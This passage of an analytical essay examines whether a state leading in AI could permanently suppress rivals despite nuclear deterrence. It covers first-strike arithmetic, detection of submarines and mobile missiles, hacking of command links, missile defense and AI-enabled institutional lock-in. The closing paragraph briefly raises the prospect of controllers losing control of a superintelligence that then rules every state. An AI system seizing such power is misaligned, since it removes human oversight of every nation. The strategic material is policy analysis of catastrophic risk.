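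Fearon thinks this mutual fear during a crisis is more dangerous than a carefully planned first strike. AI could increase that fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that as nuclear weapons on the ground become easier to destroy, their owners will move toward hair-trigger alert and treat ambiguous signals more seriously. Rendall and colleagues add that weaker states may be tempted to automate the decision to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Both sides could also enter a war expecting to win if hackers had secretly disabled one side's weapons. Fearon sees a possible benefit in the threat of hacking, because a general who suspects that hackers have broken into his systems may be more reluctant to start a complicated operation.

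The most extreme attack on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high above the United States. Its electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics and power grids across much of the country and set AI back by years, without directly destroying a city. An attacker unable to reach every data center might find this tempting. But the blackout could kill many people, and the United States would almost certainly consider it a nuclear attack.

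Lasting suppression would mean taking such risks repeatedly. If each round of strikes had a 3 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, and the leader needed a new round every two years, the chance of nuclear war within 50 years would be about 53 percent. At 1 percent per round, it would still be about 22 percent.

### The case that suppression could last

Superintelligence might let a leader avoid most of these risks. It could search satellite images, intercepted messages and financial records for hidden data centers far faster than human analysts. It could find flaws in nearly any software and use them to sabotage the rival's training runs. It could design ways to find submarines and shoot down missiles, and run factories that outproduced the rest of the world. Once the rival could neither hide its data centers nor retaliate, the leader could stop each new AI project at little risk to itself.

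In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, Chinese spies steal the best American model in early 2027. The United States responds with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing to one heavily protected site. American AI then takes over most AI research, and officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave a rival defenseless. The scenario also includes contingency plans for strikes on data centers and chip factories, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, but the United States never carries them out. In both endings, the two countries' AI systems negotiate a settlement. The scenario therefore illustrates how a lead might grow quickly, but not how one state might permanently suppress another.

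Economic growth alone would not remove a rival's nuclear deterrent. In Sytsma's economic model, an early lead sometimes grows into extreme dominance, but Fearon argues that even huge wealth would not let a state safely invade a nuclear power. The United States has about 15 times Russia's economic output but still has to be careful about Russia's vital interests.

The leader might be able to suppress a rival's AI projects without invading or disarming it. It could use superhuman hacking to make the projects keep failing, while staying below the level of violence that would provoke a nuclear response. Fearon concedes that a state could gain a great military advantage, at least for a while, if it could remove all hostile software from its own systems while disabling its enemy's systems, though he does not know whether this is realistic. But if the rival discovered the hacking and blamed the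 leader, it could threaten nuclear war to make the leader stop, so the leader would be secure only if it could withstand that threat.

### Submarines, mobile missiles and command links

In a November 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways a state could try to escape nuclear retaliation: destroying all of its rival's weapons in one strike, cutting the communications needed to launch them, or shooting down the missiles. They think AI could help with each, but that a state would find it very hard to be sure of success.

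Submarines are the hardest targets. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely on low-frequency sound. But modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and guide underwater drones. The defender could jam the sensors or deploy decoys that play recordings of submarines.

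An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time. With an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would have only a 60 percent chance of finding them all. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. China has about six nuclear ballistic missile submarines and the United States has 14, so China would be easier to disarm at sea.

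Missiles on trucks are more vulnerable because satellites can photograph them. States already collect more images than their analysts can study, but AI is good at recognizing patterns in large amounts of data. China displays some launchers in parades, which gives other countries pictures to train AI on. But the defender can hide trucks in tunnels, cover roads with netting and build cheap decoys. In a crisis, the defender could also destroy some of the satellites.

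An attacker could prevent retaliation without finding every weapon by attacking the command links. A bunker 700 meters underground may survive any missile, but its occupants still have to send orders to the forces outside. As a defense, Fearon proposes disconnecting command systems more thoroughly from other networks and using randomized codes printed on paper. Hacking might also disable the links only temporarily, in which case the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored.

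### Missile defense

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes the most detailed argument that AI could defeat these forces. It imagines the United States or China, whichever is well ahead in AI, launching a surprise attack on the other in the mid-2030s. In peacetime, most nuclear weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations the attacker knows. Only a few submarines would be hidden at sea. Missiles from nearby submarines or from orbit could arrive in under ten minutes, while the target's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

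The attacker would still miss some weapons and would have to shoot down any that the victim launched. The essay says the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. They would stop about 24 warheads on average, if decoys fooled none of them. The essay argues that AI could make weapons so cheap that a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in space.

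Even a very good defense leaves a large risk. Suppose the attacked state has 600 warheads, roughly China's total in 2025, and each surviving warhead has the same independent chance of getting through the defense.

| Share destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Defense stops 90% | Defense stops 99% | Defense stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 99% | 6 | 47% | 6% | 0.6% |

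The three right-hand columns give the chance that at least one warhead reaches its target. The real risk could be higher, since a flaw that lets one warhead through might let many through.

The defender also has other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably and nuclear weapons smuggled into the attacker's country in peacetime, perhaps along with illegal drugs. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, where an enemy navy could not follow them. Some of these responses would be very dangerous, particularly hiding nuclear weapons in foreign cities.

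### Acting without a test

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe the report, and even a president who did would have to risk the country's cities on thousands of machines and people working correctly the first time. Fearon thinks AI might improve simulations of a strike, but that it would be very hard to tell whether their predictions had become more accurate or only more convincing.

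*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula that shows why certainty matters so much. If a first strike succeeds with probability *π*, costs *I* to prepare and causes a loss of *D* if it fails, then it is worth attempting only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Suppose the losses from a failed strike would be 100 times the cost of preparing it. To justify the strike, success must be worth at least 102 times the cost of preparation if it has a 50 percent chance, about 12 times at 90 percent, and about twice at 99 percent. A modest increase in confidence could therefore make a first strike much more tempting.

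The same paper claims that fear of disaster would not hold back the race to AGI in this way. In its model, the first state to get AGI dominates the other completely, so the loser cannot retaliate and a state gains no safety by waiting. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but it does not show that AGI would defeat submarines and missiles. If Fearon is right that second-strike forces would survive, fear of retaliation would still restrain the leader.

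### Speed, length of lead and willingness to kill

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. A fast leader could open a "window of vulnerability" before its rival responded. The rival might not notice, because AI that only analyzes existing satellite images leaves no visible trace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nuclear forces change slowly. Formal construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Decoys, extra patrols and a higher state of alert take much less time, so a state could use them to protect its forces before new submarines were ready.

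Rapid progress in AI would not be enough if the lead were short. The leader would have to build its sensors and interceptors as well as design them, and 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide. It might disguise some of them as data centers in space, but one successful spy could expose the plan. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. The paper's date for the whole scenario may be too late. It predicted that AI would handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, but the best models of late 2026 already often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Still, America's lead over China is currently only about seven months. AI research by AI could widen that lead, but China could also erase it by stealing the weights of one good model.

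A leader might first bomb its rival's chips to gain time to build the means of a disarming attack. Such strikes could gain roughly one to five years, about as long as that work would take. But the bombing would also put the rival's nuclear forces on alert. Its missile trucks would leave their garrisons and its submarines would go to sea, so a later surprise attack would be much less likely to succeed.

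A first strike also depends on the leader's willingness to cause and accept deaths. Even a successful strike could kill millions of people. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads might reduce that to tens of thousands, which could make an attack seem more acceptable. The essay also suggests that autocracies and states already at war may tolerate heavier losses. That is plausible, but Soviet leaders held back from attacking China in 1969, and an autocrat whose country loses a city may also lose power.

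The leader could instead reveal that it could disarm its rival, then demand surrender. If the rival believed this, the leader could stop the rival's AI program without killing anyone. But the revelation would show the rival what it had to defend against, and the rival might decide the leader was bluffing. The leader would also have to consider other nuclear powers. If China disarmed the United States, for example, it would have to expect Britain and France to respond.

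### Making dominance permanent

A leader that succeeded in all this would still have to keep its position for generations. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make this possible. A state could record its goals digitally and have AI systems carry them out. Computers can keep many copies of the record and repair damaged ones by comparing them with the others. If each of five copies had an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted, the chance of most being corrupted would be about one in 100,000. The AI systems would not grow old or retire, and the state could replace any that drifted from its goals with a copy of the original. Finnveden and his colleagues think such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years.

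If they are right, suppression would no longer be vulnerable to the elections, successions and loss of public patience that have ended many earlier campaigns. The yearly risk of failure could then keep falling, which lasting suppression requires. But their argument assumes an institution that already has enough economic and military power to defend itself, so it does not explain how one state could overcome another's nuclear weapons. Keeping many copies of the AI systems protects only against later damage. If the systems misunderstood their goals from the start, every copy would preserve the same mistake.

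A democracy that locked in suppression this way would prevent future voters from ending it. Katzke and Futerman worry that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could also use it against their own country. Those people might lose control of it, though, because the fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Rendall and colleagues warn that the AI might end up ruling every state, including the one that built it.
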